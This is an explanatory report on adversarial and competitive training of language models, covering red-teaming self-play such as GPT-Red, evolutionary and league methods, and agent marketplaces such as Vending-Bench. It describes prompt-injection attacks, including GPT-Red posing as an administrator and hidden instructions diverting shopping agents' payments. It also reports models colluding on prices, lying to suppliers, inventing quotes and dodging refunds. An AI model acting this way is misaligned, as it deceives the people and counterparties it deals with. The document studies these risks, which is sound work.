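Developers have long hired people to try to make a model misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Some attacks are jailbreaks, which are meant to persuade a model to give harmful help. Others are prompt injections, which hide instructions in material an agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Developers can reward the model for resisting recorded attacks, but it may learn to resist only the kinds it has seen. An attacker that keeps learning can supply new kinds.

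*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents a version of this idea called Self-RedTeam. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a single model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. Self-RedTeam improved safety by 17.33% more than training the defender against an attacker that did not learn. Because the two roles share weights, the model that learns to refuse harmful requests also learns to get past refusals, which raises the same concern as Bob's bluffing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also describes a practical problem, that the defender can come to dominate, and addresses it by training the attacker alone first.

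OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale, as *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes. GPT-Red is an attacker that started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. In each episode it receives a goal, such as getting a defending agent to leak simulated private data, and may alter one piece of material the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. In self-play, reinforcement learning then updates both the attacker and the defender.

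The rewards are usually not exactly zero-sum, because the defender has to finish its original task as well as resist the attack. If it ignores a planted instruction but gets the user's spreadsheet wrong, both sides can fail. Their interests still conflict over whether the attack works. In early runs against a single defender, the attacker tended to end up repeating a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses.

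This training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. Language models have therefore already competed in training at frontier scale, which the game-playing and proposer–solver experiments did not reach.

OpenAI included attacks from GPT-Red in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of the attacker in training each production model since GPT-5.2. In a test modelled on a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in one particularly hard class, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to GPT-Red. A smaller controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that training against an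 adapting attacker helps, because defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against frozen attackers.

GPT-Red itself is under strong competitive pressure, in a setting that rewards deception. In one test outside its training, it pretended to be a trusted administrator and got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price. But GPT-Red is a tool for testing and training other models. OpenAI also mixed ordinary tasks into its training, partly to preserve its honesty.

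OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to read GPT-Red's attacks, ignore them and complete the user's task. Training it to imitate GPT-Red's transcripts could have taught it the attacker's deceit. Although GPT-Red was learning as it attacked, GPT-5.6 had no one to bluff or threaten and nothing to gain from dishonesty. The most likely side effect is too much suspicion, and OpenAI does test whether its models refuse reasonable requests. The published account does not state what share of GPT-5.6's training consisted of these attacks.

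OpenAI thus guards against teaching its products deceit by training the attacker and defender as separate models. This is a design choice, and a developer that wanted to save memory could train one model in both roles, as Self-RedTeam does. OpenAI also plans to teach agents to resist persuasive peers. It already knows from GPT-Red how to train an adversary, so for this training it may well use one that learns instead of a fixed script.

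## Populations and evolutionary search

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders to keep its attacks varied. Researchers have long used groups of models, called populations, for this purpose. The members of some populations compete directly, while in others a program scores each member separately and copies the best.

Selection therefore doesn't require interaction. A coach who picks sprinters by their times may choose among runners who have never met, and each runner can improve their chances of being picked only by running faster. Unlike the sprinters, wrestlers picked by their record against each other are under competitive pressure in the sense that matters here, because the coach rewards whatever beats an opponent.

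### Population-based training

Every training run depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A bad choice can ruin a run that takes weeks. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a way to adjust these settings during training. One version works like this:

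1. The developer starts a population of models with different hyperparameters, and each model trains separately.
2. At intervals, a program scores every model on the measure the developer cares about.
3. The program replaces each model in the bottom 20% with a copy of a random model from the top 20%.
4. It multiplies each of the copy's hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2, so that the copy tries slightly different settings.
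5. Training resumes, and at the end the developer keeps the best model.

In reinforcement learning, Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 models. With 40 models, their method averaged 106% of the human level on a set of 3D games, compared with 93% for random search with the same number.

The members share only their scores, weights and hyperparameters. Whether a model survives depends on how the others score, but it can't do anything to lower their scores, so there is no more rivalry than in GRPO's relative scoring. Selection and competition can also occur at different levels. In one experiment, each of the 45 members was a pair of opponents, one network generating images and the other trained to tell them from real ones. Each network competed only with the other network in its pair.

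Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that language model developers have made little use of this method. Their version trains eight copies of a small Qwen model on tasks with verifiable rewards, and the copies never interact. On a set of logic puzzles, the population averaged 77.6%, compared with 75.4% for eight independent runs with the same total compute. They did not compare the population with a single run given all of that compute, though a frontier developer would have to choose between those two options.

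### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, came from a population whose members did meet. DeepMind used this population to prevent the cycles that simple self-play can fall into. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of twelve learning agents with three roles:

- Three **main agents**, one for each of the game's races, were the ones DeepMind meant to keep. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past members of the league. The other 15% went to past exploiters and to older main agents they could no longer beat.
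- Three **main exploiters** trained only to beat the main agents. When one won more than 70% of its games against them, or ran out of time, the league saved a frozen copy as a future opponent and reset the exploiter to its starting point.
- Six **league exploiters** looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. The league saved copies of them under a similar rule, but reset them only a quarter of the time.

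A win was worth +1 and a loss −1. The league favoured difficult opponents when choosing among past players, giving each a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that player and p is a positive number. An opponent the agent always beats is never chosen, and if p is 1, one it beats half the time is chosen five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

An exploiter could play poorly in general, as long as it exposed a weakness in other players. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. By the end of the full run, the league had produced almost 900 distinct players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server.

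The agents learned StarCraft from human games as well as from competition. They first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. This alone put them above 84% of players, and later training penalised them for departing from human play. Vinyals and colleagues found the human data critical to good performance. Language models also start with human examples, so a league of them would start from a similar position.

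The league's agents interacted, had opposed rewards and faced opponents that adapted. They had some room for deceit, because each side sees only part of the map and can hide what it is building. They could not talk or make deals. AlphaStar's networks could only play StarCraft, so this competition did not train a general-purpose model.

If a developer copied this design for language models, discarding the exploiters and keeping the main agents, as DeepMind did, would not be much of a safeguard. DeepMind's main agents competed too, and were rewarded only for winning and following human strategies. In a league of negotiators, the main agent would have spent its whole training trying to get the better of others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, by contrast, faced GPT-Red's attacks while learning to finish a user's task.

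*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to such a league for language models. Four teachers write programming problems, and four students try to solve them. All eight are adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to one frozen model with 7 billion parameters. A teacher's reward for a valid problem is the share of the student's attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. The system uses a version of AlphaStar's matchmaking to pair teachers with students. Every ten training steps, it replaces the weakest quarter of each group with altered or combined copies of the strongest.

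When a single model played both roles, it ended up writing problems it could already solve. In the population, the problems kept getting harder, and the students' success rate rose and fell as each side caught up with the other. The eight adapters averaged 27.0% on a test of recent competition programming, compared with 17.3% for the single model. But each adapter got as much training as that one model, so the population used several times more compute. As in other proposer–solver training, the rivals had very little opportunity to use social strategies, because they didn't converse and a program checked the answers.

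### Evolving programs and agents

The most widely used evolutionary systems evolve computer programs rather than model weights. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. The system prompts Gemini models to modify promising earlier versions, runs the new versions, and stores them with their scores. The better ones are then used in the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the user's function measuring fitness.

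A search typically takes thousands of samples from the models, and AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on the best known construction in about 20% of them. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

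Others soon built open versions. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, reports that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In July, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that all Google Cloud customers could use it.

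AlphaEvolve has contributed to frontier training. Google Cloud reports that it made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. But this sped up training without changing what training rewarded. The candidate programs are never run against each other, and Gemini's weights stay the same however many of the programs it suggests succeed.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) evolves coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, the code around a model that determines its tools and how it approaches a task. The system keeps an archive of working agents, including some that aren't the current best, and chooses parents from it to produce new versions. The score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The rules for keeping agents and choosing parents stay fixed, so agents can't change how they are selected.

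Later systems change what counts as success or what the agents may edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, which lets agents also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The agents in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) interact cooperatively, by sharing experience.

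### Evolving rivals

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI, evolves programs to compete in Core War, a programming game from 1984. In the game, small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini writes and modifies warriors, and the system looks for one that does well against the winners of all the earlier rounds. To keep the search varied, the system replaces an old warrior with a new one only if the new one behaves similarly and scores higher.

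The score rewards surviving and eliminating others. A two-warrior battle has 2 points, spread evenly over time and shared equally by the warriors still running. If both survive, each gets 1. If one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5, so each warrior gains what the other loses.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, using 1,000 search steps each time. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. In the main experiment, they ran 96 separate lineages for many rounds, and the warriors improved against opponents they had never met. Playing against up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

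The Core War programs compete in an arms race with opposed scores, but each has at most 100 instructions and cannot make promises or threats. GPT-4.1 mini is not trained on the results. A developer could train a model on the winning programs, but this would mostly teach it to write good Core War code.

### Evolving weights

Evolution strategies do change a model's weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method makes 30 copies of a model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores every copy on the task. It then moves the original model towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) writes the update as

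θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where θ stands for the weights, α is the step size, N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, and Zᵢ is that copy's score, standardised within the group as in GRPO. Suppose there are two copies and a single weight. Noise of +1 gives a score of 1, and noise of −1 gives a score of 0. The standardised scores are then +1 and −1, so the update is α · ½ · (1 + 1) = α, and the weight goes up.

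On Countdown, a number puzzle, evolution strategies raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement-learning method reached 55.1%. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) disputes that advantage. It found that evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO without clearly beating it, and that they caused models to lose abilities they already had.

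*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al., 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a version of evolution strategies that uses a simpler kind of noise to train models with billions of parameters about a hundred times faster. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) then halved the number of evaluations needed for each direction of noise and tested the resulting method on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

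The noisy copies never interact, so this relative scoring involves no competition either. Qiu and colleagues found less reward hacking with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning when they trained models to give concise answers. They attribute this to the method rewarding a whole neighbourhood of similar models, which makes it harder for one exploit to dominate training. An evolutionary method is therefore not inherently more likely to teach bad behaviour. But if a developer scored the copies by having them bargain with each other, evolution strategies would reinforce successful bluffing just as reinforcement learning would.

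Each method fails at least one of the conditions for the kind of competition that could teach a general-purpose model social vices:

| Method | Members compete directly | Room for social strategies | Changes a general-purpose model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training of language models | No | None | Yes |
| AlphaStar league | Yes | Some | No |
| PopuLoRA | Yes | Very little | Yes, through adapters |
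| AlphaEvolve | No | None | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | None | No |
| Digital Red Queen | Yes | None | No |
| Evolution strategies | No | None | Yes |

### What a league of frontier models would cost

A rough estimate shows why nobody has published a league of full-size frontier models. Suppose that:

- each model has a trillion parameters, like Kimi K2.5;
- running a model takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter, and training it takes 16, because the training software also stores gradients and running averages;
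- the league has twelve learners, like AlphaStar's;
- each learner needs as much compute as one ordinary reinforcement-learning run;
- an adapter is a thousandth of the size of the model it attaches to, which is about the ratio in PopuLoRA.

Training a full model then takes 16 terabytes, and training twelve takes 192. Twelve adapters take about 0.2 terabytes in total, plus 2 for the frozen model they share. These figures exclude working memory, which depends on episode length.

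| Arrangement | Memory for training | Compute, in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve full models | About 200 terabytes | About 10 |
| Twelve adapters on one model | About 2 terabytes | About 10 |
| One model playing every role | About 20 terabytes | About 1 |

At 200 gigabytes per processor, 200 terabytes would fill the memory of about 1,000 processors, which a leading company could spare. Compute is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's training of GPT-Red used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of its main models, or roughly one extra run, while a full league would take around ten. Adapters save little compute, because the whole underlying model still has to process every word an agent writes.

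Giving the exploiters less training would save compute but could make them ineffective. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's league. Training the exploiters for the original number of steps took more than ten days per period, and with fewer steps they were too weak to keep up with the main agent.

Using one model for every role takes by far the least compute, since both sides of each game train the same weights, so a developer trying to save compute has a reason to choose it. But it also makes an attacker's habits most likely to reach the released model, as with the critic in DeepMind's debate experiment. Adapters are safer in this respect because the developer can delete the exploiters' adapters without changing the shared model.

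### Choosing between checkpoints

Even a developer that uses none of these methods saves versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, then tests them and builds on the one it likes best. The checkpoints vary, later models inherit their weights, and only some checkpoints have successors. This meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution, so one could object that frontier models are already under evolutionary pressure.

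Checkpoints compete when a developer chooses among them, but the pressure is usually weak. Choosing one checkpoint out of ten supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about what the developer wants. Doing this every week for a year would supply at most about 170 bits. A reward for success or failure also supplies at most one bit per attempt, but SPADE's small experiment alone had about 190,000 attempts. A single choice between an honest checkpoint and a manipulative one could still matter a great deal, because bits don't measure importance.

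Xu and colleagues' results suggest that selection helps most when the candidates differ widely and the developer selects repeatedly. They repeated their logic-puzzle experiment with badly chosen hyperparameters, which made most ordinary runs deteriorate. Picking the run with the best validation score gave an accuracy of 45.9%. Repeatedly replacing failing models with copies of better ones, without changing the hyperparameters, raised the population's average to 70.1%. With well-chosen hyperparameters, repeated selection didn't help. The best ordinary run scored 78.0%, and the best member of the selected population scored 77.8%. A company comparing a few checkpoints from one healthy run has candidates that differ little, and it doesn't select repeatedly.

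Selection among checkpoints can still favour deception, because a checkpoint that hides its faults during testing is more likely to be kept. But the checkpoint would be deceiving the developer, and could do so even if it were the only candidate.

A developer could turn this into competition by having ten checkpoints negotiate with one another and keeping the one that got the best deals. That would favour the best bluffer of the ten. But if the developer didn't also use the negotiations to update the weights, it could select only from the bluffing that ordinary training had already produced.

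## Agent marketplaces as training grounds

Checkpoints that negotiate with one another would form a small agent marketplace, a real or simulated market where AI agents buy, sell, bid or negotiate. Such a market can be a test of how finished models behave, a service in which finished agents trade for users, or a training environment in which a model's deals determine its reward and change its weights. Only a training environment puts a model under competitive pressure, but tests and services can supply material for training environments.

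### Vending-Bench and its competitive version

In Vending-Bench 2, a test from the startup Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. It sets prices, answers customers and haggles by email with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Its score is its final bank balance, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the published score is an average over five runs. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed.

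Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a final balance of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.20 for the previous best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 also behaved worse than earlier models when trying to win. It colluded on prices, deceived other players, exploited a desperate one, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity. After promising a customer a $3.50 refund, it considered telling her that the payment was on its way, rejected that as dishonest, and then considered not replying because she would probably give up.

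The prompt encouraged this by telling the model to "do what it takes to maximize profits" and that only the final balance would count. Anthropic isn't certain how much the wording mattered, but warns developers to be careful about telling Opus 4.6 to maximise one narrow measure. A prompt affects only the run it appears in, but if a developer used the final balance as a reward in training, the push towards profit would carry over into the model's later behaviour.

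In Vending-Bench Arena, several rival models run vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating prices with another, at $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water, and invited that rival to join them.

In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol faced Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) summarises. Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

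Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting a price agreement can pay very well. Suppose 300 customers want a drink. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a $65 profit. A machine that charges $2.14 could sell all 300 and make $192, at least until the others respond.

If a developer used the final balances to update a general-purpose model, the Arena would meet all five conditions for competitive pressure. The sellers compete for the same customers, adapt to one another during the year, and have many chances to lie and break promises by email. Training could reinforce collusion as well as betrayal, because a price agreement that the sellers keep raises all their balances at the customers' expense.

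Dishonest agents don't always win, though. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in an earlier round with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* reports that he was citing Andon Labs' results.

Running the test does not change any model's weights. Andon Labs briefly shared its Opus 4.6 transcripts with Anthropic, but on the condition that Anthropic use them only to help diagnose the behaviour.

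### Magentic Marketplace and Project Deal

Microsoft researchers built a market with many more participants. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own language-model agent. The customers' agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The measure of how well a customer does is

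U = V × F − P

where V is what a complete order is worth to the customer, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. An order that normally costs $20 is therefore worth $40, and buying it for $18 gives the customer 22. Paying $18 at a restaurant without the live music the customer wanted gives −18.

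When the agents could choose among the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible total benefit for customers. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Some businesses also put invented awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions in their descriptions. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but several worked on GPT-4o and two small open models, and hidden instructions often diverted all of those models' payments.

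Bansal and colleagues did not train any model on the results. They describe the market as static, because neither the agents nor the market had to learn from past transactions, and they suggest adding learning as an extension. Sellers trained against buyers that stay fixed would learn to exploit whatever weaknesses those buyers have, and the findings give some idea of what sellers would learn here. Against these buyers, answering first would probably work better than offering a lower price or telling a clever lie. Inventing an award would also work against GPT-4o.

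Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. Nobody could intervene once trading began, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the much stronger Opus 4.5.

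Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Anthropic did not make this market especially competitive, and it does not report training any model on the deals.

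### From purchases to training data

By 2025, companies had begun to offer agents that shop for their users. Bansal and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator, which navigates websites as a human customer would. They also describe a protocol for agent-initiated payments that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

An agent buying from a shop with fixed prices has nobody to bargain with. Bansal and colleagues point out that developers designed these early shopping agents, and the customer-service agents that businesses use, assuming the other side was not an agent. There will be large numbers of real negotiations between agents only if businesses use agents too. It is unclear whether OpenAI trains models on what its agents buy.

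A developer that wanted to learn from such a service could start with its logs. Suppose selling agents bluff in 10 of every 100 negotiations, and the developer trains its next model to imitate only the most profitable deals. If 40% of the negotiations with bluffing are profitable enough to include, and 20% of the honest ones are, the training data will contain 4 examples with bluffing and 18 without. Bluffing's share has risen from 10% to about 18%, although no agent learned anything during a negotiation. If the developer's agents often trade with one another, and it repeats this process with every release, the result is a slow kind of self-play. Anthropic trains Claude partly on data from users who have agreed to it, but has not said whether this includes negotiations.

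User feedback is a less likely source of pressure, judging by Project Deal. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Ratings like these would hardly reward an agent for getting a better price. But they wouldn't discourage it from lying to the other side either, because the user would rarely find out.

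A simulated market is a more direct route because a program already calculates the score. A final bank balance is a verifiable reward, like a passed unit test. Real businesses can provide the material for such simulations. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines run by AI agents in company offices, with more than $14,000 in sales (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). It has since moved on to cafés and stores, and AI Engineer (2026) describes how their operating histories can become repeatable evaluations. A developer could turn such an evaluation into a training environment just by running it many times and using the scores as rewards. Companies that already sell training environments could also sell simulated economies.

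### The training that Anthropic removed

Anthropic confirmed in the Opus 4.8 system card, quoted in the review *Claude Opus 4.8*, that a released model, Opus 4.7, had related training focused on "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic later found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. According to a post reproduced by Backlist, Andon Labs' findings played "a small part", apparently in that decision. A test can therefore influence training even if nobody trains on its transcripts.

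Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still fixed prices, though less than before, and showed none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that the company had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But it was worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, accepted supplier prices about twice as high, and lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. The review suggests that dropping the training may also have made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection.

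This is the known case closest to what people fear from competition in training, since a leading company trained a released model to deal with adversaries and found that it became less honest. But Anthropic's explanation doesn't specify whether the adversarial agents were learning, frozen or scripted, so the training may not have met the condition that the opponent adapts. The business tasks alone could also have caused the dishonesty, since models have become more deceptive when trained to win over simulated customers who never learn.

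The comparison between the two models is also hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 had behaved much like Opus 4.7, but it isn't known whether Opus 4.6 had the same training. Part of Opus 4.8's poor business performance may come from excessive reasoning. At its highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, which filled its context and forced it to condense its memory more often. With less reasoning it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

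Removing the training also did not give the model strong ethical objections to cheating. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, its reasoning was usually that it might get caught. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

Deception came back in a later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 inventing a lower quote from a competing distributor to get a better price from a supplier. The model also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In the Arena, it was the only model to propose price-fixing when playing against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it was working on new training meant to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. Either Fable 5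 had this training and it did not work well enough, or the deception came from something else.

### Learning opponents or fixed ones

Researchers trained models to bargain long before the current generation of agents. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues trained a small neural network to divide a set of objects with a partner who valued them differently. It learned to feign interest in objects it didn't want so it could later concede them. The researchers froze the partner's weights because when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language. In SPIRAL's more recent negotiation game, a small language model bargains with a copy of itself, so the opponent learns too. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model to trade against learning opponents. The closest any has come to reporting such training is Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.7.

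One view is that training in agent marketplaces is the natural next step, because agents are starting to handle real money and a model that pays scammers is a bad product. General ability doesn't seem to be enough to make a model bargain well. Opus 4.8 bargained worse than Opus 4.7 despite being more capable in most respects, although the stronger model did get better prices in Project Deal. Training against fixed opponents also has limits. SPIRAL's learner stopped improving at reasoning once it had worked out how to beat a fixed opponent, and OpenAI found that defenders became more robust when their attackers kept learning.

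The argument for using scripted or frozen counterparts instead is that they take less compute and behave more consistently. If a developer used Vending-Bench 2 for training and compared eight attempts in each GRPO group, one group would take 480 to 800 million tokens. A scripted supplier adds almost no tokens, while each rival run by a language model adds another long run. Learning rivals also make progress hard to measure. If a model's average balance rises from $5,000 to $7,000, the model may have improved, or its rivals may have got worse. With frozen rivals, the developer can compare the two figures directly.

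Ordinary commercial skills probably don't require opponents that learn, because a developer can script dozens of simulated suppliers with different habits and replace them once the model has learned to handle them all. The case for opponents that learn is stronger for resisting fraud, because real scammers adapt. A developer can train the scammer as a separate model, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, so that the released model never practises fraud.

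Separate models don't solve the problem for bargaining, because the released model has to do the bargaining. A frozen partner doesn't solve it either. *Deal or No Deal?* trained a network against a partner that never learned, and the network still discovered that feigning interest got it better deals. Fixed counterparts limit how long the two sides keep finding new tricks, but lying can still get a better deal.

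A developer can make lying less profitable by changing the reward. In a simulation, a program can check whether a cheaper quote mentioned by a model existed, and deduct money if it didn't. The deduction has to allow for the lies that the program misses. If a lie saves $200 and the program catches half of all lies, the deduction must be more than $400 before honesty pays better on average. If the program never catches a certain type of lie, no deduction is large enough, and training will favour that type.

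## Whether developers will add more competition

Competition has played only a small part in the frontier training that developers have disclosed, mainly in security work such as GPT-Red. The three main arguments that its role will grow are that models may run out of other tasks, that agents may meet rivals once they are in use, and that new companies may replace the current way of building AI with one that relies on opponents.

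### Running out of tasks

The argument from task supply has three premises:

1. Models eventually master any fixed set of tasks and stop learning from it.
2. People can't write new tasks fast enough to keep up.
3. Opponents that learn can supply new challenges indefinitely.

GRPO shows why a mastered task is nearly useless for training. If all the attempts at a question succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all of them fail. If there are eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight turn out the same is

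p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is less than 1% for a task that the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 92% for one it solves 99% of the time. A developer that kept using tasks with a 99% success rate would waste most of its computing power.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that any fixed procedure for generating training data will soon fall behind a learner that keeps improving. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *Our Path to Superintelligence* (Cameron, 2026) applies this argument to language models, whose training environments people build by hand. Cameron runs Odyssey, a company that makes world models (simulators that learn how an environment behaves). He compares a model in a hand-built environment to a civilisation in a world where fire is the only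 possible source of energy.

But a fixed environment can contain a practically endless supply of tasks. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The rules of proof stayed the same, and AlphaProof had no opponent.

The number of tasks also doesn't always limit training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning on a single example worked about as well as training on 7,500. This suggests that developers can get more out of the tasks they have. It doesn't show that one problem could take a frontier model further, because the model in the experiment probably had most of the necessary ability already.

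The premise about human writers is probably true, but people no longer have to write each task themselves. Fleet AI, which works with frontier developers, offers engineers $200,000 to $600,000 a year in its job listing *Member of Technical Staff, Environment Generation* to build software that generates training environments in large numbers. Yu and colleagues describe two methods that adapt to the model being trained. One finds problems the model keeps getting wrong and writes new ones aimed at the same weaknesses, and the other turns an agent's failed attempts at web tasks into further tasks. Developers still employ people for the most ambitious environments. According to Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Universes*, the company has a team designing realistic environments for long tasks that are well beyond current models.

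Learning opponents do have an advantage over these methods. *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience* (Guzel, 2026), also from Odyssey, describes a test in which teams of agents fight small StarCraft battles. Researchers had to replace the original version because agents were memorising its scenarios. A program can produce new maps, but Guzel argues that the hardest part of a team game is the other agents, such as an opponent who probes a formation for weak points.

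This is a good reason to train a model against opponents when its task is to deal with them. It matters little for a model that repairs software, where the difficulty is in the code. A proposer can also keep making tasks harder without trying to defeat the solver, as SPADE's designer did. Yu and colleagues treat cooperative and adversarial training as alternative ways to address the same shortage.

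Developers have little reason to change methods while verifiable rewards work so well. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. But it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is hard to check.

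On those tasks, competition could provide the missing check. Nobody can write an answer key for a negotiation, but a simulated negotiation ends in a price, and a program can compare prices. A program can also score persuasion if it ends in a vote, and strategy if it produces a winner. A shortage of tasks is therefore more likely to bring competition into these areas than into mathematics or coding. In these areas, deceit can also help an agent win.

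### Meeting rivals in use

Even a company with plenty of tasks might train models against opponents because its customers' agents will face them. This reason holds only if agents will often deal with others whose interests conflict with their own, will do it badly without practice, and need to practice against opponents who are trying to win.

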